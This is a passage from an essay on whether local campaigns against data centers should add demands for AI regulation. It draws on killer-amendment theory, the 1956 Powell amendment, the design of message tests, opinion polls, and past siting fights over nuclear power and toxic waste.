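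The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and later books that a minority facing defeat on one question can deliberately raise a second question that splits the majority. The developer in the invented town could use this tactic. If its opponents adopt the AI demand, its deficit shrinks from 30 people to 20, so it has some reason to encourage them to do so, or at least to describe them as a movement against AI.

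In a legislature, the tactic can take the form of a "killer amendment", which turns a bill that would have passed into one that fails. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, set out what has to be true for this to work. A majority must prefer the original bill to the existing law. A majority must also prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer the existing law to the amended bill. That sounds contradictory, but it can happen with only three legislators:

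| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Original bill | Existing law | Amended bill |
| Legislator 2 | Amended bill | Original bill | Existing law |
| Legislator 3 | Existing law | Amended bill | Original bill |

Legislator 3 wants no bill and proposes the amendment. Legislator 2 likes the amendment and votes for it, so it passes two to one. Legislator 1 can't accept the amended bill and votes with Legislator 3 to defeat it. Legislator 2 voted honestly both times and ends up with their worst outcome, which they could have prevented by voting against the amendment.

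This gives experienced legislators a defense, and the tactic rarely seems to succeed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House votes from 1953 to 2004 for bills that failed after the House amended them, and judged that only five fit the pattern.

In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), the sociologist David Snow and colleagues distinguished four ways a movement can bring its message and potential recruits' beliefs together. "Bridging" means reaching people who already agree but have no link to the movement. "Amplification" means making a value people already hold feel more urgent. "Extension" means widening the message to cover concerns that matter to potential recruits but were incidental to the movement's original aim. "Transformation" means persuading people to see the matter in a new way.

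The four types of frame alignment help estimate how hard a group would be to win over. People in the overlap already support both demands, so a campaign can reach them with bridging alone, and the size of the overlap shows how many people it could recruit with little effort. People who worry about AI but have no view on data centers need extension. The 15 neighbors who dislike AI rules need transformation, the hardest of the four.

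The effect of extension also depends on which group does it. An AI safety group that starts talking about electricity bills is adding an issue many residents care about a lot, while a residents' group that starts talking about human extinction is adding one that few of its own members raised. Snow and colleagues described extension as a way to attract outsiders, and it could do that for both groups while still annoying existing members of the residents' group.

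The theories are compatible because a campaign can attract bystanders, as Schattschneider expected, while losing part of its old majority, as Riker expected. Even decades afterwards, it is hard to establish which effect was larger.

### The Powell amendment

Riker's best-known example comes from 1956, when the US House of Representatives was considering a bill to help build schools. In July, Time magazine reported that the bill would spend $1.6 billion on 300,000 classrooms over four years. The Supreme Court had ruled school segregation unconstitutional two years earlier, but many southern districts had not complied. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black Democrat who represented Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that defied the Court.

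Powell was sincere about the amendment. *The Powell Amendment*, an article from before the vote, reports his argument that federal money for segregated schools would help southern districts get around the law and put buildings in places that would make no sense after desegregation. The article also predicted that the amended bill might pass the House on northern votes but would certainly die in the Senate.

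The House adopted the amendment and then voted down the amended bill. School aid came up again in 1957 and 1960, with different results. The votes on the amendments below are from Voteview, an online archive of congressional votes (*84th Congress > House > Vote 122* and *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*). The rest are from Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*.

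| Year | Question before the House | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Add the Powell amendment to the school bill | 225 | 192 |
| 1956 | Pass the amended bill | 194 | 224 |
| 1957 | Kill a school bill that had no such amendment | 208 | 203 |
| 1960 | Add a Powell amendment to a new school bill | 218 | 181 |
| 1960 | Pass the amended bill | 206 | 189 |

Riker's explanation fits the three-legislator example. Southern Democrats wanted school aid without desegregation, like Legislator 1. Northern Democrats wanted both, like Legislator 2. Conservative Republicans wanted no federal school aid and voted for the amendment to sink the bill, like Legislator 3.

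The votes are at least consistent with this. Since 225 members supported the amendment, 224 opposed the amended bill, and about 418 voted, the overlap formula shows that at least 31 or so must have voted for the amendment and against the bill. But that alone doesn't prove a plot, because a Republican who sincerely favored desegregation and opposed federal school aid would have voted the same way.

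Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine described this difficulty five years later, when a similar proposal reached the Senate (*Debate on S.1021, Federal Aid to Education Bill, Bush Amendment*, 1961). He listed the kinds of people who might support tying school aid to integration. Some sincerely thought the link would advance integration, or that aid without it would delay integration. Others opposed school aid, or opposed both causes and hoped to defeat them together. Still others expected the proposal to fail and enjoyed making Democrats vote against integration. Muskie supported both causes and wanted them to run separately instead of "harnessed together". He argued that one group wanted to use school money to force integration and another feared this, that each group's existence guaranteed the other's, and that together they could defeat any bill that raised the issue.

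In the same debate, Senator Jacob Javits of New York quoted Powell, who by then chaired the House education committee, as saying he had decided not to offer the amendment again "because I am confident it will kill this legislation". Congress eventually passed the two measures as separate laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred federal money from segregated programs, and a large school aid law followed in 1965.

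### Whether the amendment really killed the bill

Powell's later opinion does not prove what happened in 1956. The main dispute is over whether the bill would have passed without the amendment, since the House never voted on that version. Finocchiaro and Jenkins recount that Krehbiel and Rivers (1990), and later Gilmour (2001), doubted Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats supported the original bill. If those members were always going to vote no, the bill would have failed regardless and the amendment changed little.

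The 1957 vote is some evidence for the doubters. That August the House defeated an anti-segregation amendment, according to the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, but still killed the school bill. Mackie (2003), in the chapter *Assuming irrational actors* from *Democracy Defended*, uses the same episode against a different part of Riker's account. Legislators who wanted both school aid and desegregation could have saved the 1956 bill by voting against the amendment. Riker said they didn't dare because their constituents would not have understood. But the same legislators voted against the amendment a year later, which Mackie argues refutes that explanation.

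Clinton and Meirowitz tested whether House members expected the 1956 amendment to kill the bill. They estimated the political positions of 583 members from 452 votes over the three Congresses and compared two statistical models, one of which required members to have treated a vote for the amendment as a vote to kill the bill. The model without that requirement fit the votes much better, though Republicans came closest to behaving as if they expected the amendment to kill the bill. This is evidence against a widely understood plot. It is weaker evidence on whether the amendment killed the bill, since an amendment can do that without anyone planning it. The test also assumed that members' preferences did not change between 1955 and 1960, and its estimates for Democrats were imprecise.

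The best evidence on Riker's side comes from whip counts, the private polls in which party leaders sort their members into categories such as "yes", "leaning yes" and "undecided" before important votes (Evans 2011, *Growing the Vote*). Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found the 1956 count in the archives. In that count, enough southern Democrats were listed as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to have passed easily.

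That evidence deserves more weight than the 1957 vote, because it concerns the same bill in the same year. It is not conclusive, since telling a party leader that you are leaning yes costs nothing, and some of those members might have changed their minds under pressure at home. The 1957 bill was also a much closer loss, by 5 votes instead of 30, which is what you would expect if the amendment had cost the 1956 bill some support. The amendment probably did drive away southern votes, and it is more likely than not that it killed the bill. But the House passed a school bill with a Powell amendment in 1960, so the combination was not always fatal. (That bill never became law.)

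Like Powell, data center campaigners who want AI rules believe in both causes, and a sincere supporter of both can split a coalition as effectively as an opponent can. But the two cases differ in salience. Finocchiaro and Jenkins note that all five killer amendments scholars had identified before their search involved race, an issue on which legislators feared their voters. Few data center opponents seem to feel nearly as strongly against AI regulation as southern voters did against desegregation. In terms of the invented town, the real score for neighbors who dislike AI rules may well be closer to −1 than to −3, which would keep them in the package.

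Members of Congress who recognize a killer amendment can vote it down and keep the original bill, but a resident whose group adopts an AI demand may never get a vote on it, and the easiest way to object is to stop attending.

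## Testing a wider message before using it

A campaign can estimate how many people would stop attending by first testing the wider demand on a sample of them. Comparing campaigns that have already widened their demands with those that haven't is less informative, because a group that adds an AI demand may also face a worse project or live in a more liberal town, and either could explain its turnout. Randomly choosing who reads which message avoids this problem. The groups will then be alike on average in every other respect, so a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the messages.

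### Four groups

The simplest useful test randomly assigns people to four groups. One group reads a narrow message, for example that a proposed data center would raise power bills and take farmland, and that the county should refuse it. Another reads a wide message, for example that AI companies are building systems they may not be able to control, and that the law should make them test those systems before release. A third group reads both messages, and a fourth reads neither. Everyone then answers the same questions about whether they want to stop the data center, whether they favor the AI law, and whether they would sign a petition or go to a hearing.

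The partners in a coalition will care about different comparisons. Suppose 60% of people who read only the narrow message want to stop the data center, compared with 55% of those who read both messages. Suppose also that 60% of people who read only the wide message favor the AI law, compared with 66% of those who read both. Combining the messages has then lowered support for the neighbors' goal by five points and raised support for the AI campaigners' goal by six.

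A test like this measures only the net change. In the invented town of 100 people, 15 neighbors left and 20 other people joined, so the test would show only a five-point gain. To detect the departures, researchers have to ask people about data centers before showing any message, then report the original opponents' results separately. They could also ask the same people the same question before and after the message, but people like to seem consistent and may stick to their first answer.

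Measuring what people do is better than asking what they would do. For example, an online test can end with a link to a real petition, and the testers can count the signatures.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 60% of people back the narrow demand, and a campaign wants to notice if a wider message moves that figure by five points. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

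n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.55 or 0.65. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of noticing a real change of that size. The answer is 1,529 people for a fall and 1,466 for a rise, so about 1,500 per group and 6,000 for all four groups. Smaller tests can detect only larger changes:

| People in each group | Smallest change the test will usually notice |
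|---|---|
| 70 | 23 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 500 | 9 points |
| 1,500 | 5 points |
| 6,000 | 2.5 points |

A small test is especially misleading for organizers who hope that widening the message does no harm. With 500 people per group, the test would miss a real five-point loss in support nearly two times in three.

Comparing parties takes far more people. To test whether the wide message loses five points more support among Republicans than among Democrats, the campaign has to estimate the effect in each party separately. The difference between the two estimates contains the random error of both, which doubles the number needed to 3,000 per group from each party. With two parties, the total is 6,000 per group, or 24,000 people for the whole test, four times as many as before.

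Measuring rare actions also requires large samples. Detecting a drop from 10% to 8% in the share of people who would go to a hearing takes about 3,200 people per group. Howell Township has only about 8,000 residents, including children, so a township that size could not run such a test alone. Campaigns in many towns would have to pool their members or settle for detecting only large losses.

### Adding other policies to climate policy

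Climate campaigners have argued for years about widening their message, particularly over the Green New Deal, which joined climate policy to jobs and social programs. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested this approach on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. They ran two conjoint experiments, in which people judge hypothetical packages of randomly chosen policies so that researchers can estimate how much each policy adds to support. Across 40 policies, they found that adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee made climate packages more popular, especially among people of color.

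Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, a summary for campaigners with the same title as the study, reports that adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionized clean energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 points. Support rose more among Democrats than Republicans, but none of the economic policies reduced Republican support. Two of the researchers, Stokes and Mildenberger (2020), made the stronger claim that such combinations expand support "even among Republicans".

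A later experiment found no gains at all. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, surveyed 2,521 American adults in 2021, half of them liberal and half conservative. One group rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement. The other four groups rated the same policies, each paired with something else. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support):

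| What people rated | Liberals | Conservatives | Change in overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policies alone | 0.71 | 0.44 | |
| With social justice measures | 0.73 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.73 | 0.44 | None |
| With better roads, bridges and railways | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| With a pause on new environmental regulations | 0.59 | 0.46 | −0.08 |

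Answers were on a four-point scale, so a fall of 0.05 is equivalent to about one person in seven moving down a point. Both losing combinations put off one side without winning over the other. The pause on regulations was meant to please conservatives, but their support barely changed while liberal support dropped.

Marshall and colleagues suggest that people weigh the part of a package they dislike more heavily than the part they like. If so, the invented town example overstated support for packages. In one version, 15 neighbors scored stopping the data center +2 and AI rules −1, and stayed in the coalition because the sum was positive. If dislikes count double, their sum is zero and they leave, which cuts the package's backers from 75 to 60.

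The two experiments' results differ partly because they added different policies. Each person in Marshall and colleagues' redistribution group saw one of four policies, chosen at random: higher taxes on households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, or union jobs in clean energy. Only the union jobs policy resembles the job policies that did best in the earlier study, and averaging the four together may have hidden a gain from it. With about 500 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small gain. But Marshall and colleagues chose their simpler design because voters usually consider only one or a few packages at a time. Their result is therefore the better guide to a petition, since a person on a doorstep sees a single demand.

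General AI regulation probably resembles the roads and bridges more than the social justice measures, because most Republicans in the Annenberg survey also said the government had done too little. If so, adding it to a data center petition would change support very little. A real campaign might do worse, though, because Marshall and colleagues deliberately left out parties and politicians, whereas voters would hear about AI rules from someone like Sanders. A campaign may also decide that a loss is worth it. Marshall told UC Santa Barbara that policymakers might still want to combine causes "even if this comes at a cost to popularity".

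### How people react to AI rules and AI risks

Researchers have tested messages about AI regulation more often than messages that combine it with local data center complaints. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between pairs of invented AI rules. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose about 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first. That 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gap for either who held authority or where the rules applied.

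Americans shared the preference for safety and wanted government to be in charge, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. This is mildly disappointing for campaigners who think only an international rule would prevent a catastrophe. Across the seven countries, left-right ideology did not affect which rules people preferred, which suggests that conservatives would not reject safety rules on principle. But every option was an AI rule, so the experiment cannot show how someone who came to a meeting to save a field would react to any of them.

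Another worry is that talk of extinction might make people care less about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British. Different groups read five news headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and opening lines from real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

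The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant difference. The larger third experiment found no such drop. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

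This is good evidence that one person can worry about both. It doesn't show whether that person would want to belong to a group that campaigns on both. One programmer left a joint protest in London, unwilling to "lend weight" to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments provide little evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of institutions. A residents' group could have a similar problem if its committee spent its evenings on AI bills instead of the zoning file.

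### Which AI harms move people to act

Catastrophic risk does poorly in tests against other reasons to act on AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least, so a person saw each message about three times. Jobs ranked first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk came last.

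The method measures only how strongly people prefer each message to the others. There was no group that saw no message, so the results cannot show whether the winning message would move anyone to act or whether the losing one would put anyone off. Wording also mattered. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" scored so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average. None of the six themes concerned data centers.

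Messages about AI helping someone build a weapon appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so they may be useful in Republican towns. Weapons built with AI's help are also a catastrophic risk. A campaign that wants to mention catastrophe might lose fewer people by talking about weapons than about machines escaping control, though nobody seems to have tested this on data center opponents.

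Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on surveys that the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, ran in June 2025 with about 2,000 people each in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment among the problems people considered important. But when asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Around 60% were also concerned about losing control of AI, so catastrophic risk does about as well as jobs when people are asked only whether they are concerned. The foundation wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, and would presumably have preferred a result that made this easier.

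A randomized trial by Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, did include the environment. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the group reports that it showed each of 3,467 British adults one of 11 arguments about AI's harms and measured their willingness to act. The argument about environmental harm was the most effective, and the one about extinction was the least. Job losses ranked much lower than the environment, although people mention them most often when asked about AI. Anger was more closely linked to willingness to act than fear was.

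Jobs ranked first in one study and well down the list in the other. The populations and arguments differed, but the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest another reason. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore seem compelling without leading people to act.

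If the British trial split its sample evenly among the 11 arguments and a control group, each had about 290 people, which is enough to distinguish the highest-ranked arguments from the lowest but not those ranked next to each other. The group's own funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, warns that messages may work in a survey and fail in real mobilization. It also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among recent funders. According to the ZNetwork article, that fund now gives more than a third of its grants to groups organizing around data centers and AI. The fund therefore has an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

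An online experiment by Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and co-authors comes closest to testing whether complaints about resources lead people to support regulation. Negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. The effects were similar whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the messages. Because the messages were about energy, participants may have had energy rules in mind, so the results may not reflect their views on safety testing.

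In the British trial, the kind of argument residents make did best and the extinction argument did worst. This is some evidence that AI safety groups have more to gain from a joint message than residents' groups do.

Simply mentioning AI may do little. In March 2026 the research firm Escalent and the marketing agency Hahn asked 3,417 people in 13 states how they would react to learning that a local data center supported AI. Escalent's *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026) reports that 26% said it would make them more supportive, 25% said less supportive, and 43% said it would make no difference. People are bad at predicting their own reactions, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it gives a campaign no reason to expect that mentioning AI alone will bring neighbors to a hearing.

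### A halt or clear rules

Organizers who can't afford an experiment often rely on polls, but the results depend heavily on what alternative the question offers. In a May 2026 poll paid for by Heatmap, a majority of voters supported a national halt to new data center construction, including 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans. Rural voters were almost ten points more likely than others to favor a halt.

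Two months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI rules, paid Morning Consult to ask voters which policy they preferred. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 57% preferred "clear rules" and 23% a moratorium on all new data centers. Both results can be true, because someone may support a halt when the only other option is to oppose it and still prefer rules. If the two polls reached similar people, roughly six in ten supporters of a halt would rather have rules.

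ARI's wording probably raised support for the rules, because the question listed their benefits ("transparency, community input, and protections against higher bills") but none for the moratorium. Still, its poll may better predict a real campaign, since the industry will certainly offer something short of a ban. When ARI asked in the same poll about a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for its grid connection and went through public review, only 24% of respondents would still stop it.

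Third Way, a think tank that opposes a ban, paid for a poll in which 48% of respondents said a temporary ban on data centers would lower electricity prices. A ban ranked 15th among 17 proposals for cutting electricity costs. Reporting these results in *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, Becker and Sagatelova (2026) write that support for a national moratorium "doesn't extend far beyond the Beltway". But the results don't measure support for a moratorium, because someone who wants one over noise, farmland or AI could still doubt that it would lower prices.

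Their question about support for data centers also included rules to reimburse communities for water and electricity. Opposition fell to 41%, in the same month that Gallup found 71% of respondents opposed to a data center in their area.

Support for data centers also depends on location. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, found narrow support for data centers "in the U.S." and narrow opposition to them "in your community". Climate Power favors clean energy, and the poll's headline result was that people would accept a local data center that ran on wind and solar power.

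| Who paid | Date and sample | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way | February–March 2026, 1,000 voters | Would a temporary ban lower electricity prices? | 48% yes |
| Climate Power | April 2026, 1,003 voters | Support or oppose data centers in the US | 43% support, 34% oppose |
| Climate Power | Same poll | Support or oppose one in your community | 35% support, 44% oppose |
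| Heatmap | May 2026, 4,118 voters | Support or oppose a national halt | Majority support |
| ARI | July 2026, 2,202 voters | Clear rules or a moratorium | 57% rules, 23% moratorium |

None of these questions mentioned general AI regulation. The "clear rules" in ARI's poll are rules for data centers. The Sanders bill would stop construction until Congress passes AI legislation. A poll that asked only about a halt cannot show how many supporters that condition would add or remove.

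### The test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned data center opponents to hear a narrow demand, a wide one, or both. Koyama and colleagues describe research on public opinion about data centers as limited, and experiments are rarer still. The climate studies tested other policies on the general public. Social Change Lab compared single arguments and did not test the effect of adding one to another.

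Global Strategy Group showed that pollsters can find voters in counties with contested data centers. It identified the counties from Heatmap's records of local disputes and interviewed 272 rural voters there, who were much more hostile to data centers than voters overall. But a message test that split 272 people into four groups of 68 could reliably detect only a change of more than 20 points.

Larger tests are feasible. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (Stanford Daily, 2026) describes an experiment that tested 17 climate messages on 31,324 Americans, or around 1,800 per message. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people in each of two countries, roughly $4 a person. At that price, recruiting 6,000 people would cost about $25,000, and recruiting the 24,000 needed to compare parties would cost about $100,000. Recruiting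 opponents would cost more because researchers would have to screen about 10,000 people to find 6,000, and rural residents of contested counties are even harder to reach.

A campaign can also test messages directly on the public. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run with the British branch of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, that reached over 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. Some advertisements for local events gave an urgent instruction, and others a polite invitation. Data center groups could run a similar trial with two versions of an invitation to a hearing, one of which mentions AI law, and count how many people come in response to each.

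Testing a message on residents simulated by an AI model would be cheaper than testing it on real ones, but it is a poor substitute. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) polled simulated residents and found net support for data centers of 41 points in Taylor County, Texas, and net opposition of 5 points in Loudoun County, Virginia. Voters turned sharply against data centers in the year to August 2026, and a model trained on older text could easily have missed most of that change. Polls and experiments with real people also go out of date, so a result from spring 2026 may no longer hold.

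The organizers should decide how large a loss they would accept before they see any results, because afterwards each partner will be tempted to pick the comparison that suits it. They should also test the message against a developer's likely reply. Half of each group could then read, for instance, that the campaign is now against AI in general and that the company will pay for the grid and publish its water use. Given how many of ARI's respondents preferred rules to a halt, people might support the campaign after reading only the wide message but drop out after reading the company's offer.

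## Comparing past siting fights over nuclear power, toxic waste and fracking

A message test records how people react on one day, so it can't show what happens to a coalition over several years as opponents respond, partners fall out and courts rule on the laws it wins. Past campaigns give some idea. The fights over nuclear power, toxic waste and fracking all began with people objecting to a hazard near their homes, and in each, some campaigners eventually sought a statewide or national law.

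### Nuclear power, from one headland to a statewide vote

In spring 1958 the Sierra Club, a California conservation group, received a confidential letter about the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The sender wanted to stay anonymous, not knowing "how far the long arm of PG&E reaches", according to *Battle for Bodega Bay* (Wellock, 1992). PG&E planned to build a power plant, which turned out to be nuclear, on Bodega Head, a headland north of San Francisco on the San Andreas Fault.

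The first objections to the Bodega Head plant were mostly about scenery and the harbor. Sonoma Magazine's *How Bodega Head Almost Ended Up with a Nuclear Power Plant* describes opponents who ranged from ranchers and students to former communists and far-right libertarians, much like the crowd in Howell. David Pesonen, a law student and part-time editor for the Sierra Club, widened the argument with a booklet that criticized nuclear power as well as the site, according to FoundSF's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*. The club's board was reluctant to criticize nuclear power itself. PG&E gave up the site in 1964, so the opponents won without having to agree about nuclear power.

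In 1966 PG&E proposed a nuclear plant farther south, at Diablo Canyon, and the Sierra Club split over it. Its director, David Brower, wanted to protect the coastline. Its board president, William Siri, argued that one big nuclear plant would keep coal plants and dams out of wild areas, and the members sided with Siri, according to High Country News' *The divide over Diablo*. By 1976 the club had changed sides, and its president, Kent Gill, signed the official ballot argument for Proposition 15, an initiative to restrict nuclear power throughout California. Pesonen helped lead the campaign.

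Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) describes the deadlines in Proposition 15. Existing plants would have to cut their output to 60% of capacity if, after one year, federal law still limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to $560 million. The state would allow no new plants unless the legislature decided within three years that proof of safety was within reach. After five years, existing plants would have to cut their output by another 10% a year unless two-thirds of the legislature had found that the safety systems worked and that radioactive waste could be stored safely. In the strictest case, nuclear power in California would have ended by June 1987.

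The state had only three working nuclear plants, but companies were building four more and planning another 24, according to *Special Report*, an article from before the vote. Supporters called the measure safety rules, while opponents called it a shutdown. On June 8, 1976, voters rejected it 67.5% to 32.5% (4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430), according to the state's ballot record, *Nuclear Power Plants*.

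### Why Proposition 15 lost

Money is one likely reason Proposition 15 failed. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had about $7 million to spend, while supporters had $1 million. PG&E's analysis, *California's Proposition 15*, concluded that voters thought the measure was too drastic. PG&E had opposed the measure and had reason to favor this explanation, but there is some independent support for it. On June 2, less than a week before the vote, the California legislature passed three narrower nuclear bills. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that these bills may have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative's harsher limits were premature.

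A survey of more than 1,000 Californians also fits this explanation. Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, a study for the research institute RAND, found that people's opinion of nuclear power depended most on how likely they thought radioactive waste was to harm future generations. One of the legislature's bills dealt with waste, so undecided voters who worried about it could see the state acting without having to close any plants themselves.

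Party seems to have mattered less, though researchers disagreed. Hensler and Hensler found no evidence that opposition to nuclear power belonged to a broader ideology. Another analysis of California voters, *Is nuclear power just another environmental issue*, found that attitudes to nuclear power were much more partisan than attitudes to the environment in general. Both could be right if general environmental attitudes were barely partisan at the time.

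Six more states rejected similar restrictions that November, according to The Daily Capital News, a Missouri newspaper. Washington's measure got 33.4%, almost the same share as California's, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 325*. Less restrictive measures did better. Ballotpedia's *Nuclear issues on the ballot* lists some of those in the table below.

| Where | When | What voters decided | Result |
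|---|---|---|---|
| California | June 1976 | Strict conditions on existing and new nuclear plants | Defeated |
| Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon, Washington | November 1976 | Strict conditions on nuclear plants, such as approval by the legislature | All defeated |
| Missouri | November 1976 | Whether utilities could charge customers for power plants still under construction | Voters banned the charges |
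| Kern County, California | 1978 | Whether to accept one proposed nuclear plant | 70% against the plant |
| Montana | November 1978 | Whether new nuclear plants should need voters' approval | Approved |

Missouri's measure was about bills, Kern County's vote was about a single site, and Montana's measure gave voters a veto without asking them to judge whether nuclear power was safe. These are close to the demands that win data center votes now. The comparison is imperfect because two of the votes came two years later, and people may have become more hostile to nuclear power in the meantime. But Montana rejected one measure and then approved the other before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, so the accident cannot explain the change.

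### The narrower laws and the Supreme Court

The legislature's three bills sounded modest. One barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to reprocess used fuel, and another barred them until it had approved a way to permanently dispose of highly radioactive waste. The third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Existing plants and those well under construction were exempt, so nobody would lose a job or a source of electricity right away.

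For new plants, though, the bills could be as strict as Proposition 15, because the technologies they required were many years away. Supporters of the initiative who mainly wanted to stop new construction had, in effect, succeeded, but those who wanted to close the existing plants had not.

PG&E and another utility sued in 1978, arguing that federal law preempted California's waste-disposal law. The Supreme Court upheld the state law in 1983 in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The decision depended on the law's purpose. Congress had put the federal government in charge of nuclear safety and left economic questions to the states, such as which kinds of power plant to build and what customers should pay. A state ban based on safety would therefore be invalid. California said its ban had an economic purpose, because without a permanent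 place for the waste, storage pools could fill up, costs could rise unpredictably and reactors might have to close. In 1976 a state Assembly committee had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related."

The Court accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators who vote for the same bill can have different reasons. All nine justices agreed with the result, but Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens thought a state could also ban new plants for safety reasons.

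So it may have been lucky for opponents of nuclear power that Proposition 15 lost. The initiative's stated reason was harm to "the land or the people" of California, which would have been very hard to defend under the Court's reasoning. Even in 1976, legal experts disagreed about whether it could survive a challenge. The narrower laws were written not to take effect if the initiative passed, so California could have ended up with no ban at all if voters had approved it and the courts had then struck it down.

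The initiative still deserves some credit for the narrower laws. The Court noted that the legislature passed them as an alternative to it, and legislators had a strong incentive to act before June 8. So a broad demand that two-thirds of voters rejected probably helped produce a law that has lasted fifty years. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a more extreme demand makes a moderate one easier to accept. It worked in California because someone had moderate bills ready and the extreme demand was a real threat. Most data center groups do not have one million dollars and enough signatures for a statewide vote.

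The ban is still in force because neither California nor the federal government has ever found that a proven way to dispose of the waste exists. In 2026, state legislator Lisa Calderon proposed ending the ban with AB 2647. By May, lawmakers had reduced the bill to a study, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, according to the state press release *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (2026).

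In California's nuclear debate, the arguments and alliances have changed since 1976. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that lawmakers now worry less about waste and more about getting all of the state's electricity from clean sources by 2045. *AB 2647*, an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026), lists the state's electrical workers' association among the bill's supporters. In 1976, the president of one electrical workers' local signed the ballot argument for Proposition 15 with the president of the Sierra Club. The Sierra Club, whose members had sided with nuclear power in the 1960s, opposed even the study.

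### Toxic waste at Love Canal

Love Canal was a working-class neighborhood of Niagara Falls, New York, next to a half-dug canal. The Hooker Chemical Company had filled the canal with about 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it and sold the land to the school board, which put an elementary school there. For about two decades, residents complained of odors and substances rising to the surface in their yards. The city sent people to cover the substances with dirt or clay.

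In 1978 Lois Gibbs asked the school board to transfer her son, who was often ill, to another school. The board refused because other parents might ask for the same thing, according to *Love Canal*, an account by CHEJ, the organization Gibbs later founded. Gibbs began knocking on doors and found that many families had health problems. The Love Canal Homeowners Association formed that August and soon had about 500 member families.

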